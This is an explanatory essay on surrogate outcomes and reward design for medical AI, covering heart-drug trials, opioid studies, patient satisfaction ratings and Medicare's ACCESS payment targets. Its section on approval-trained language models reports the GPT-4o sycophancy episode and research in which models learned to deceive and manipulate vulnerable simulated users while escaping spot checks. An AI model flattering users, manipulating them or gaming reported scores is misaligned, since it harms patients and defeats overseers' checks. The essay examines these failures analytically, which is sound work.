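After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that can turn into a fatal rhythm, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested encainide and flecainide in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. A system rewarded for reducing extra heartbeats would have scored well and kept prescribing the drugs.

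CAST is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that tends to go with better outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse. One cause is that the treatment also does harm in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that deaths from abnormal heart rhythms were 3.6 times as likely on the drugs, even though the extra beats had been the warning sign for those deaths.

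The paradox can also arise when a hidden factor affects both the early and the later outcomes. In old records, motivated patients may do their exercises, feel better at three months and walk better at a year. If a new app improves early scores by cheering people up, without making them exercise, an index fitted to those records will predict a later benefit that does not occur. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can happen even when the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measures.

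Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose a treatment raises early scores by 10 points in robust patients, who would do well anyway, but doesn't change their later scores. In an equal number of frail patients, it lowers early scores by 2 points and later scores by 5. The average early score rises by 4 points, while the average later score falls by 2.5.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes in both treated and untreated patients. Second, treatment must shift the whole range of surrogate values upwards or leave it unchanged. Third, among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The third condition almost certainly did not hold in CAST. It is also the hardest to check early, because that requires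 late outcomes from treated patients.

### When early relief is a good guide

An early PRO has an advantage over a heartbeat count because feeling better is valuable in itself. It is also a fairly good surrogate when the late outcome is the same symptom and recovery has nearly levelled off. The six-month knee score meets both conditions. A score two weeks after surgery would mostly reflect the effects of the wound. Even at three months, 18% of Christensen's total-replacement patients scored worse than before their operation, compared with 8% at a year.

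Opioids for chronic pain have the opposite pattern. *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia* (Froentjes, Barrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled 27 randomised trials in people with osteoarthritis or chronic low back pain. The table shows how likely patients on opioids were to get meaningful relief, compared with the control groups.

| Length of trial | Relative chance of relief | 95% confidence interval |
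|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks | 1.42 | 1.08 to 1.89 |
| 4 to 12 weeks | 1.04 | 0.84 to 1.30 |
| 12 weeks or more | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |

In the short trials, about a third of the control patients got meaningful relief, so the ratio implies that nearly half of the patients on opioids did. A bandit algorithm would learn to prescribe opioids if it were rewarded after two weeks, but a reward given after five months would not favor them.

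Tolerance is one likely explanation, and opioids can also make people more sensitive to pain. But the table compares different trials, not the same patients over time. Froentjes and colleagues also counted dropouts as having no relief, so some of the decline may come from patients who quit because of side effects. Average pain scores were 6.1 points lower on opioids in the short trials and 2.9 points lower in the long ones, a weaker trend that could be due to chance.

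Trials that first gave everyone opioids and then randomised only those who responded found a lasting benefit: patients kept on opioids were 1.29 times as likely to get relief as those taken off them. Froentjes and colleagues excluded these trials from the main analysis because taking opioids away from the control group can cause pain. Excluding them was right for deciding whom to start on opioids, though a minority of patients may do well on opioids for longer.

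Even a late pain score can miss some harms. *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* describes OPAL, a trial in 347 people with acute back or neck pain. Opioids were no better than placebo at six weeks, so an early PRO would have been enough to reject them. After a year, patients who had taken opioids had more pain, and 20% were at risk of opioid misuse, compared with 10% on placebo. A system that treats chronic pain needs a measure of misuse in its reward from the start, because a patient who is becoming dependent may report good relief for weeks.

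### Clinicians' forecasts

On the day of treatment, a doctor can also predict how a patient will be doing in a year. Developers could train on that forecast without waiting, and the doctor can draw on things the records leave out. In the New York lung cancer study, clinicians' ratings of what patients could do predicted death much better than the patients' own ratings did.

However, someone who can predict which patients will do well may not know which treatment will help them. Before CAST, cardiologists would probably have predicted fewer deaths on the drugs. They would have based their forecasts on the same extra heartbeats, and so repeated the surrogate's error.

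A clinician's forecast is more useful as one input to a surrogate index, which combines early measures to predict a late outcome. Athey and colleagues note that researchers often weigh early results by rather ad hoc judgement. Their regression instead weights each measure by how well it predicted the late outcome. The forecast's weight would depend on how much it improved past predictions of one-year scores beyond the patient's own report, and would be close to zero if it added nothing.

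The forecaster shouldn't know which treatment the patient had. A surgeon who believes in partial replacements will predict better results for them, and the index would then count the surgeon's confidence as a benefit to the patient.

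## When the system learns to please instead of to heal

Waiting a year to collect a knee score guards against mistaking early relief for recovery, but a system can still learn to influence the answer. A score can rise because patients got better, or because someone asked at a good moment, raised patients' hopes or enrolled only people who were about to improve anyway.

Satisfaction ratings are even easier to influence. A patient with a cold may ask for antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus. If the doctor prescribes them, the patient may give five stars, but a week later their cough will be no better than it would have been without the pills. A system rewarded for high ratings would learn to prescribe antibiotics, while one rewarded for better scores on a PROM about coughing would learn that they make no difference.

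### Do satisfied patients do worse?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence that pleasing patients is dangerous. Fenton and colleagues used a national US survey in which 51,946 adults rated their care overall from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They averaged these five answers and compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter.

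In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 8.8% higher healthcare spending and 9.1% higher prescription drug spending. They were also more likely to be admitted to hospital. Over an average of 3.9 years, their risk of death was 26% higher (95% confidence interval 5 to 53%), after adjustment for age, income, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and earlier use of care.

One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. This probably happens, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. The extra spending is about $400 per person per year, and that much care would have to be extremely dangerous to raise mortality by a quarter.

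Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, offer another explanation, which is that very ill people get more attention from their doctors and may rate them more highly for it. High ratings would then go with early death even if the doctors did nothing wrong. Fenton's group had anticipated this objection. Their satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and when the group excluded people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the difference in mortality grew to 44%. But a count of diseases is a crude measure of how close someone is to dying. Other researchers reanalysed the same survey and found a clear link between satisfaction and deaths that medical care couldn't have prevented, but no clear link with deaths it could have prevented. This suggests that the patients'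 illnesses explain the pattern better than their treatment does, although splitting the deaths left fewer in each group, so the analysis could have missed a real link.

Other studies point the opposite way. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review, found that better patient experiences were associated with better clinical outcomes and safer hospital care. *The Association of Longitudinal and Interpersonal Continuity of Care* followed 1,219 Medicare patients for five years, and those who reported more continuity with their doctor were less likely to die. These results are also open to confounding, since people who look after themselves may get on better with their doctors too.

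Sanghavi and colleagues avoided much of this confounding by taking the care and the ratings from different patients of the same clinician. They used Medicare claims to measure how much low-value care the patients of 100,743 primary care clinicians received. The measure covered eight services, such as prostate cancer tests for men over 75 and early scans for simple back pain. The ratings came from a separate survey, and very few patients were in both datasets. When they sorted clinicians into ten groups by how much low-value care their patients got, the average ratings of any two groups differed by at most 0.058 points out of 10. The exception was waiting times, which patients rated about 0.45 points worse where low-value care was most common.

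This is good evidence that doctors don't generally get better ratings by ordering pointless tests. But most of the eight services are tests and scans that patients may never have asked for, and the list doesn't include antibiotics or opioids.

The link with ratings is much stronger for antibiotics. Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) studied over 8,000 video appointments for coughs, colds and similar infections at a US telemedicine company. About 91% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with 86% of those who got some other prescription and 73% of those who got none. The doctors chose whom to treat, so confounding may account for part of the gap, but a system that learned from these ratings would prescribe too many antibiotics. The 86% is more encouraging, because it suggests that many patients mainly want the doctor to do something about their symptoms.

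The evidence on opioids is mixed. Sites, Harrison and colleagues (2018) found that people with joint and muscle conditions who took more opioids were more satisfied with their care. They used the same national survey as Fenton and colleagues, so their result could also arise because sicker patients see their doctors more and like them better. Schwartz, Tai and colleagues (2014) found no link in emergency departments between satisfaction scores and whether patients had received painkillers.

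The US government's hospital survey used to ask patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Hospitals' payments depended slightly on the answers, and doctors complained that this pushed them to prescribe opioids. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, removed the pain questions from the payment formula starting in fiscal year 2018, though it knew of no study showing that they had increased prescribing. In January 2018 it replaced them in the survey with questions about whether staff had talked to patients about their pain, and in October 2019 it dropped those too.

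That decision was cautious, but it meant the survey no longer recorded whether patients had been in pain. Asking whether staff did everything they could gives a satisfaction rating, whereas asking how often pain was well controlled gives something much closer to a PRO.

### Picking the best-rated of many options

A rating that is only loosely related to health can be harmless in a survey and still be a bad reward. Suppose a system can choose among many options, such as different replies to the same question. Each option has a health benefit, which varies between options with an SD of 1, and a pleasingness, which varies with an SD of 2. The patient's rating is the sum of the two. If both follow a normal distribution and the system picks the best-rated option, the expected gain in health over a random pick is

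gain = m × (σH² + ρ × σH × σP) ÷ √(σH² + σP² + 2 × ρ × σH × σP)

Here σH and σP are the SDs of health benefit and pleasingness, and ρ is the correlation between them. m is how many SDs above the mean the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average. For n = 100 options, m is 2.51.

If health benefit and pleasingness are independent, health improves by 2.51 × 1 ÷ √5, or about 1.1 units. If their correlation is −0.6, health changes by 2.51 × (1 − 1.2) ÷ √2.6, a loss of about 0.3 units.

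| Options to choose from | Chosen by true health benefit | Chosen by rating, independent | Chosen by rating, correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | −0.40 |

When the two are independent, choosing by rating mostly finds pleasing options, but the best-rated one is still healthier than average. Only when the correlation falls below −σH ÷ σP, which is −0.5 here, does searching through more options make patients worse off while their ratings keep rising. With 100 options and a correlation of −0.6, the chosen option's rating is 4.0 units above average, so anyone who looked only at ratings would think the system was doing very well.

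Sanghavi and colleagues found almost no relation between ratings and low-value care, but the clinicians they studied were choosing among the ordinary options of a doctor's office. A chatbot can write thousands of replies, including some that please patients because they leave out bad news. The study's result is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a system searches for the most pleasing reply, so a correlation of −0.6 may be less extreme than it sounds.

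### Language models trained on approval

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. A language model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful is called sycophancy. In a health example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including one about "the clean burn of hunger".

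OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. According to a fuller account a few days later, a new reward based on those ratings had probably weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus.

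This is strong evidence that satisfaction ratings can make a real product worse, though the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several changes in the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them noticed the flattery immediately, but subtler flattery might have lasted much longer.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in several settings, including a therapy-style chat. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. In one example, a model encouraged a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take a small dose to get through the week.

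Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. This makes the problem very hard to find with spot checks. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and having another model filter out bad replies. These helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

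The experiment shows that a model can learn bad behaviour from users' approval alone. It can't show how often real patients would reward that behaviour, because the users were simulated and the researchers had designed some of them to reward it.

Models also go along with false medical claims. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen and colleagues told five models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked them to write a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, and the models could match the two names when asked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still wrote the misleading note every time. They refused most of these requests once the prompt allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the facts first. These models are now old, and the experiment doesn't show that training on ratings caused the problem, since a model trained to follow instructions might do the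 same.

In the longer term, people may come to depend on a chatbot that flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments concerned personal conflicts rather than illness, but a therapy chatbot deals with both.

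Cheng's result casts doubt on OpenAI's proposed remedy of giving heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Someone who relies on a chatbot's praise may stay satisfied for years. Asking people later identifies replies they regret, but not replies that left them worse off without their noticing.

### Raising the score without helping the patient

Health questionnaires are a better reward than thumbs-up ratings, because charm has less effect on the answer to "how much did your knee hurt on the stairs?" But an app that is rewarded for the answer usually also decides when and how to ask. It might ask an hour after a painkiller, or on a Sunday morning when the patient has rested. A chatbot could spend five minutes congratulating someone on their progress and then ask about their pain. If the system can vary when it asks and gets a higher reward on Sundays, ordinary reinforcement learning will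 move the question to Sundays without anyone planning it.

Raised expectations are harder to judge. A patient who hears that an exercise plan is the most advanced in the world may feel less pain, which is a real benefit even if the plan itself did nothing. Or they may feel the same pain but report less because they think they should. Researchers can't tell which happened from one questionnaire, and patients in most trials of apps know which treatment they got.

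The easiest way to get good scores is to choose patients who will improve anyway. Regression to the mean will improve the scores of people who enrol during a bad week, and a recent injury usually heals faster than back pain that has lasted ten years. If individual changes in the StayWell texting trial were roughly normally distributed, nearly a third of the people who got only a daily question about their mood improved by at least 5 points on the depression scale.

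### Medicare starts paying for patients' scores

Five points is also the improvement that Medicare now pays for. Its ACCESS model pays organisations that use technology, such as AI-guided exercise therapy for joint pain, to treat chronic conditions. The scheme started on July 5, 2026 and will run until June 30, 2036 (CMS, *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*). CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations by April 2026 (PALTmed, 2026). From spring 2027, the scheme will also cover heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

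For heart and metabolic conditions, the payments depend on measurements such as blood pressure. For mental health and chronic pain they depend on PROMs. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets these targets until the end of 2027:

| Condition | Questionnaire | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | PHQ-9 | 5 points |
| Anxiety | GAD-7 | 4 points |
| Knee pain | KOOS JR (0 to 100) | 10 points |
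| Hip pain | HOOS JR (0 to 100) | 10 points |
| Low back pain | Oswestry Disability Index (0 to 100) | 8 points |
| Neck pain | Neck Disability Index (0 to 50) | 8 points |
| Arm, shoulder or hand pain | QuickDASH (0 to 100) | 10 points |
| Pain anywhere | PROMIS function and pain interference | 2 points on each |

People who start below 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 only have to stay below 10. Pain patients also rate their pain from 0 to 10, and that rating must not rise by more than 2 points.

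For either kind of condition, an organisation can earn up to $180 per patient in the first year. Medicare pays 80% of this, or $144, and withholds half of its share until the year ends. To get the withheld $72 in full, the organisation needs at least half of its patients to meet all their targets. It can also lose money if too many patients get similar care elsewhere.

Several of the rules are well designed. Patients who stop replying count as failures, which is the safer default for missing reports. Targets are set relative to each patient's starting point, which CMS says reduces the incentive to avoid people who are far from good health. Organisations may not reword a questionnaire, reorder its answers or preselect an answer. CMS can ask for screenshots, audit the scores and take money back.

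The timing rules are weaker, because an organisation can submit a patient's final score at any time from day 185 to day 425, and an early success still counts if the patient later gets worse. Suppose a patient's knee doesn't change and each KOOS JR score has a random error of 7 points. A single later score has a 16% chance of being at least 10 points above the first. If the organisation takes three scores during the window and submits the best, the chance rises to 32%. The organisation would still need some real improvement for half of its patients to reach the 10-point gain, but much less than CMS presumably intended.

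The organisation also chooses which questionnaire to use, which affects how much a patient has to improve, although it can't switch halfway. A neck patient has to improve by 8 points out of 50 on the neck questionnaire, but only by 2 points on each of the two PROMIS scales, where the standard deviation in the general population is 10. ACCESS pays in full if half of the patients meet the target, so the organisation earns nothing more from ACCESS by helping the rest.

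The biggest weakness is that the organisations collect the answers themselves. CMS requires blood pressure readings to be transmitted by a validated cuff, not typed in by hand. Pain scores have no equivalent device, and a ban on changing the questions doesn't cover what an app tells the patient just before asking them.

No results exist yet, since the earliest final scores can't be available before January 2027. CMS planned to randomly assign 10% of willing patients to a comparison group in the first year, and an independent evaluation will compare costs, use of care and patients' outcomes. The evaluation should be more informative than the payment scores, which can't show how many patients would have improved anyway.

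### Making the answers harder to influence

The obvious fix for the weakness in ACCESS is to have someone else ask the questions. In England's PROMs programme, contractors send out the questionnaire after surgery, so the hospital can't choose a good day or stand at the bedside. This prevents coaxing at the time of the question, but not during the months of treatment before it. Using contractors also costs more, and patients may be less likely to answer a stranger.

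Asking patients later also helps, because a pep talk can lift someone's mood for three hours but seldom for three months. However, developers then have to wait longer for results, and more patients stop replying in the meantime.

Answers about specific activities are harder to influence than general ratings. ACCESS patients also rate how much they have changed since treatment began, on a single scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse". They have to remember how they felt up to a year earlier, and those who like the staff may overstate their improvement. CMS sensibly doesn't base payments on this rating, but it plans to use it to check whether the other targets are set at the right level. If patients overstate their improvement, a trivial change in their pain score will look like one that matters to them, and the targets may end up too low. Specific questions have a different weakness,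 because an app can train patients for exactly the activities on the form. Someone might get better at climbing stairs while their knee hurts just as much during other activities.

Objective measurements, such as a timed walk, can sometimes show that a system is pleasing patients instead of healing them. If a group's reported function rises by 15 points and its walking speed doesn't change, someone should find out why. But the two can differ for legitimate reasons, for example when a patient walks no faster but with much less pain. And no device can check a report of pain or low mood.

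Developers can also keep one measure out of the reward and use it only for auditing. In the example with 100 options and a correlation of −0.6, a separate measure of health would reveal that health falls by 0.3 units while the ratings rise by 4.0. In ACCESS, CMS uses the scores that organisations submit every quarter for monitoring and not for payment, but the organisations also collect these scores and know exactly what they contain. A hidden measure collected by someone else would be better, though it becomes less reliable if developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. If they test 20 versions of a chatbot and release whichever does best on the audit, the audit has become part of the selection. Williams and Carroll's models harmed so few users that an average over all users could easily have hidden the harm.

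The last option is to optimise less. When developers train a language model on ratings, they commonly use a reward such as

reward = rating − β × distance from the original model

where the distance measures how much the model's replies have changed and β sets the size of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so it can't reach the most extreme flattery. It also gives up some of the benefit. In the earlier table, choosing from 10 options instead of 100 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.19 when the correlation is −0.6, but it also cuts the gain from 1.12 to 0.69 when pleasingness and health are independent. Developers don't usually know which case they are in. If the correlation really is −0.6, a random choice beats any amount of selection.

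Going back to clinicians' ratings wouldn't remove the problem, because clinicians also like some answers for the wrong reasons. Ayers and colleagues (2023) had health professionals compare a chatbot's answers to patients' questions with physicians' answers from a public forum. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answers in 79% of comparisons. Those answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians', and the judges couldn't know whether either had helped anyone. The chatbot's answers may well have been better, but a model trained on such preferences could also learn that raters prefer long, warm and confident replies.

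A pleasant tone is probably less likely to mislead clinicians than patients about medical facts, since clinicians can spot a wrong dose. If pleasingness contributed an SD of only 1 to clinicians' ratings and were independent of health benefit, picking the best-rated of 100 options would gain 1.8 units of health instead of 1.1. Picking with a perfect measure of health would gain 2.5.

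## Combining patients' reports, later health and clinicians' judgement

Patients' reports, survival figures and clinicians' judgement each leave out information that the others can provide. Developers can combine them, but then they have to decide how much pain relief justifies a given risk of serious harm.

### Weights, limits and priorities

Suppose a clinic can choose between three policies for chronic pain. The table shows each policy's average improvement on a 100-point pain scale and the share of patients who suffer a serious harm, such as an overdose, within a year.

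| Policy | Average improvement | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise only | 2 | 0% |
| Cautious drug use | 8 | 1% |
| Liberal drug use | 12 | 3% |

The usual approach is a weighted sum:

reward = average improvement − k × share of patients harmed

Here k is the number of points of relief that would make up for one serious harm. Liberal drug use gets the highest reward if k is below 200, cautious use if k is between 200 and 600, and exercise if k is above 600.

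In a weighted sum, small gains for many people can offset a disaster for one. At k = 300, one extra point of relief for each of 300 people offsets an overdose, even though few of them would notice a single point. Errors in the scores can also offset real harm. If a cheerful app raises reported relief by 3 points without reducing anyone's pain, the reward stays the same even if one more patient in every 100 suffers serious harm.

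Developers also have to decide how much weight each goal gets before training. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) gives the example of an intensive-care reward that is 70% survival and 30% length of stay. A hospital that wanted equal weights couldn't reuse the resulting policy. The paper tests methods that learn a range of policies, so someone can choose between them later. None of these policies can be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other.

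Capping serious harm seems to avoid the need for k. Developers look for the policy with the best PROM scores among those that keep serious harm below the cap. With a cap of 2%, the clinic would choose cautious drug use. In *Policy learning under constraint*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) cap how far a policy may raise the chance of an adverse event above its level without treatment. Their method, PLUC, tries several weights on the harm and learns a policy for each. It then uses separate data to estimate each policy's harm and discards any policy whose 95% confidence interval extends above the cap. If no policy passes, PLUC recommends treating no one.

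In a small dataset, that fallback may rule out a good treatment. Even if none of 300 patients comes to harm, the true rate could be about 1%. PLUC also assumes that treatment never makes the adverse event less likely. This assumption is reasonable for a side effect such as nausea, but not for death, which a good treatment may prevent. So far, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations.

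Harm below the cap doesn't count against a policy, so the clinic would prefer one that improved pain by 8.1 points and harmed 1.9% of patients to one that improved it by 8 points and harmed nobody. A cap on the average also allows most of the harm to fall on one group, such as people with a history of addiction. Choosing a cap still implies a weight for harm relative to pain relief. Raising it from 2% to 3% would let the clinic switch to liberal drug use, which adds 4 points per patient and 2 serious harms per 100 patients, or 200 points of pain improvement per harm.

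With a strict order of priority, the clinic would minimise serious harm first and use pain relief only to break ties. It would always choose exercise, even if cautious drug use gave 50 points of relief and harmed only one patient in a million. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which develops a method for strict priorities, objects that weighted sums need expert knowledge and a lot of tuning. They do, but a strict order avoids the tuning only because it never accepts more serious harm in exchange for pain relief, however small the harm or large the relief.

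Strict priorities can fail in the opposite way when researchers apply them to pairs of patients. Many heart trials use a win ratio, which compares every treated patient with every control patient. The patient who lives longer wins, and if both survive, the comparison moves to the next outcome on a ranked list. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* (Reed and Gouda, 2025) describes EMPULSE, a trial of the drug empagliflozin in acute heart failure. Its list began with death and heart-failure events and ended with a difference of at least 5 points on a symptom questionnaire. Only 6.2% of patients died and 12.6% had a heart-failure event, so the questionnaire supplied about two-thirds of the wins. The average difference in symptom scores was 4.45 points, just under the 5 to 10 points that researchers often count as important. Listing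 death first could therefore easily mislead readers about what the drug did.

The best compromise is probably to cap rare, severe harms and use a weighted sum for everything else, provided developers publish the weights, including the weight that the cap implicitly gives to those harms.

### Weights that differ between patients

One set of weights can't suit everyone. Suppose treatment A scores 8 out of 10 on efficacy and 2 on tolerability (10 means no side effects), while treatment B scores 5 and 7. For a patient who puts a weight w on efficacy and 1 − w on tolerability,

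value of A = 8w + 2 × (1 − w) = 2 + 6w

value of B = 5w + 7 × (1 − w) = 7 − 2w

A and B are equal at w = 0.625. Someone with a weight of 0.4 should take B (6.2 against 4.4), and someone with a weight of 0.9 should take A (7.4 against 5.2). A system that used their average weight, 0.65, would give both of them A.

Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, estimate each patient's weight from a questionnaire. It might ask how far patients agree with certain statements, or how important certain activities are to them. The method assumes that a hidden preference, h, influences every answer. For a yes-or-no question,

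log odds of answering yes = a + b × h

APP-RL alternates between estimating a and b for each question and estimating h for each patient until the estimates stop changing. It then uses the cumulative normal distribution to convert h into a weight between 0 and 1. An h of 0 gives efficacy and tolerability equal weight, and an h of about 0.32 gives a weight of 0.625, where the choice between A and B switches. The weighted outcome is the reward used to train a decision tree to choose each patient's treatment.

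Patients' preferences may change, so they can answer again before each new decision. Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures to keep a clear head for college, and so gives up driving. After moving to the suburbs, he may want to drive again.

In simulations with two treatments, APP-RL picked the best one for 87% of patients after learning from 300 people, and for 97% after learning from 1,000. An earlier method picked it for 71% and 77%. These simulations left out the hardest case, where the best treatment also depends on patients' answers. The decision tree sorted patients only by their other traits, so in that form APP-RL would recommend the same treatment to two people with identical records even if one had a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.9. A simple fix would be to predict efficacy and tolerability separately, then apply each patient's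 own weight when choosing.

Such a questionnaire probably can't measure the weight precisely enough either. Agreement with general statements may show that one patient minds side effects more than another, but not whether their weight is 0.60 or 0.65, which decides between A and B. The weight also depends on the units. If tolerability were scored from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the choice between A and B would switch at 0.77.

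Discrete choice experiments, which Reed and Gouda review, measure trade-offs more directly. Patients choose between hypothetical treatments, one of which might relieve more pain but cause more bleeding, and researchers work out the weights from many such choices. People can compare only about four to seven features at a time, and the range of values that researchers show them affects the result. But small errors in the weight make little difference. For example, a patient whose true weight is 0.65 loses only 0.2 points by getting B instead of A.

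### Correcting clinicians' scores with a sample of patients' reports

Choosing good weights for the signals doesn't help if one of them is biased. Collecting a report from every patient may be too expensive, but a small sample of reports can show how far off clinicians' scores are on average.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model with a few trusted measurements. Clinicians' scores can take the place of the predictions:

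corrected average = average clinician score + average of (patient score − clinician score)

The first average covers all cases, and the second covers only those with both scores.

Suppose clinicians have rated the physical function of 10,000 patients from 0 to 100, with a mean of 60 and an SD of 12. In a sample of 200, patients also rated themselves, and their scores were 6 points lower on average, with an SD of 15 for the differences. The corrected average is 60 − 6 = 54, and its standard error is

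√(15² ÷ 200 + 12² ÷ 10,000) ≈ 1.1

Nearly all of this error comes from the 200 pairs, so more clinician scores would hardly reduce it, but having 800 pairs would halve it. If patients' own scores have an SD of 16.2, adding the clinicians' scores would lower the standard error only slightly, from 1.15 with the 200 patient reports alone to 1.07. The method helps much more when clinicians' errors are consistent. If the differences had an SD of 5, the standard error would be under 0.4.

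The 200 pairs must be representative of all 10,000 cases. Suppose only half the patients would ever reply, and they rate themselves 6 points below the clinician, while the others would have rated themselves 12 points below. If clinicians rate both halves the same, the true average is 51, but the method would give 54, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52 to 56. Researchers should therefore pick the 200 patients at random and follow up until nearly all of them answer.

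Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula matches one survey statisticians have had since the 1970s, and warns against using a single correction for both groups when comparing treatments in a trial. Suppose clinicians overrate function by 3 points on an old drug and by 9 points on a new one, because the new drug causes fatigue that they miss. Subtracting 6 points from both averages biases the comparison by 6 points in the new drug's favor, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that bias. Correcting each group separately removes it but leaves fewer pairs for each correction. With 100 pairs per group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points.

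### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Developers can also try to infer a reward from what clinicians write. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, did this with the records of 25,370 intensive-care stays:

1. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and scored the stay from 1 (a sudden, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). It also rated how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment.
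2. A neural network learned a reward for every four-hour step, so that in a pair of patients, the one with the better score tended to get the higher total. Pairs counted more if their scores were far apart and their summaries were informative.
3. Offline reinforcement learning used this reward to learn doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.91 and 0.92). Patients whose doctors had stayed closer to the learned policy spent more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner. These links were stronger than the same links for policies with simpler rewards, but the link with mortality was about as strong for all the policies.

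As in the vasopressin study, confounding could explain much of this. Tan and colleagues also found that patients got less fluid and fewer drugs when their doctors agreed with the policy, but this follows partly from the definition of agreement. The policy recommended little treatment for milder cases, so any doctor who gave those patients a lot counted as disagreeing with it.

The reward reflects the judgement of the doctors who wrote the summaries and the researchers who wrote the scoring instructions, with no direct input from patients. The instructions rank every survivor above everyone who died. They also rank a prolonged death above a sudden one, though many people would reverse that order. A patient who moves to hospice care or decides against more intensive treatment will usually get a 3, meaning a poor outcome, even if that is what they wanted. The clinicians followed the same scheme,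 so their agreement with the model doesn't settle whether these rankings are right. Doctors also write the summaries around the time of discharge, before anyone knows how the patient will be doing at home six months later. Asking patients at six months would be an obvious improvement.

### Who should choose the weights?

Patients and doctors can disagree widely about which outcomes matter most. *Management of Acute Stroke in the Older Person* describes a survey in which 785 heart patients gave similar weights to death, heart attack and stroke, while 164 clinical trial authors were much more concerned about death. Patients over 85 gave stroke the most weight. Reed and Gouda cite a survey on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, in which patients ranked kidney failure requiring dialysis as the most important outcome and long-term survival tenth. Physicians ranked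 dialysis sixth and survival second.

Patients have the stronger claim because they live with the result. Clinicians can reply that they know better what the result involves, since a patient who reads "stroke" may picture a full recovery, but that is mostly a reason to describe the outcomes better. Vaanholt, Kok and colleagues (2018, *Are component endpoints equal?*) asked patients about eight possible outcomes of heart procedures, and distinguished a minor stroke with symptoms lasting under 24 hours from a major one causing permanent disability. They used best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst items from short lists, which is probably easier than giving each item a number.

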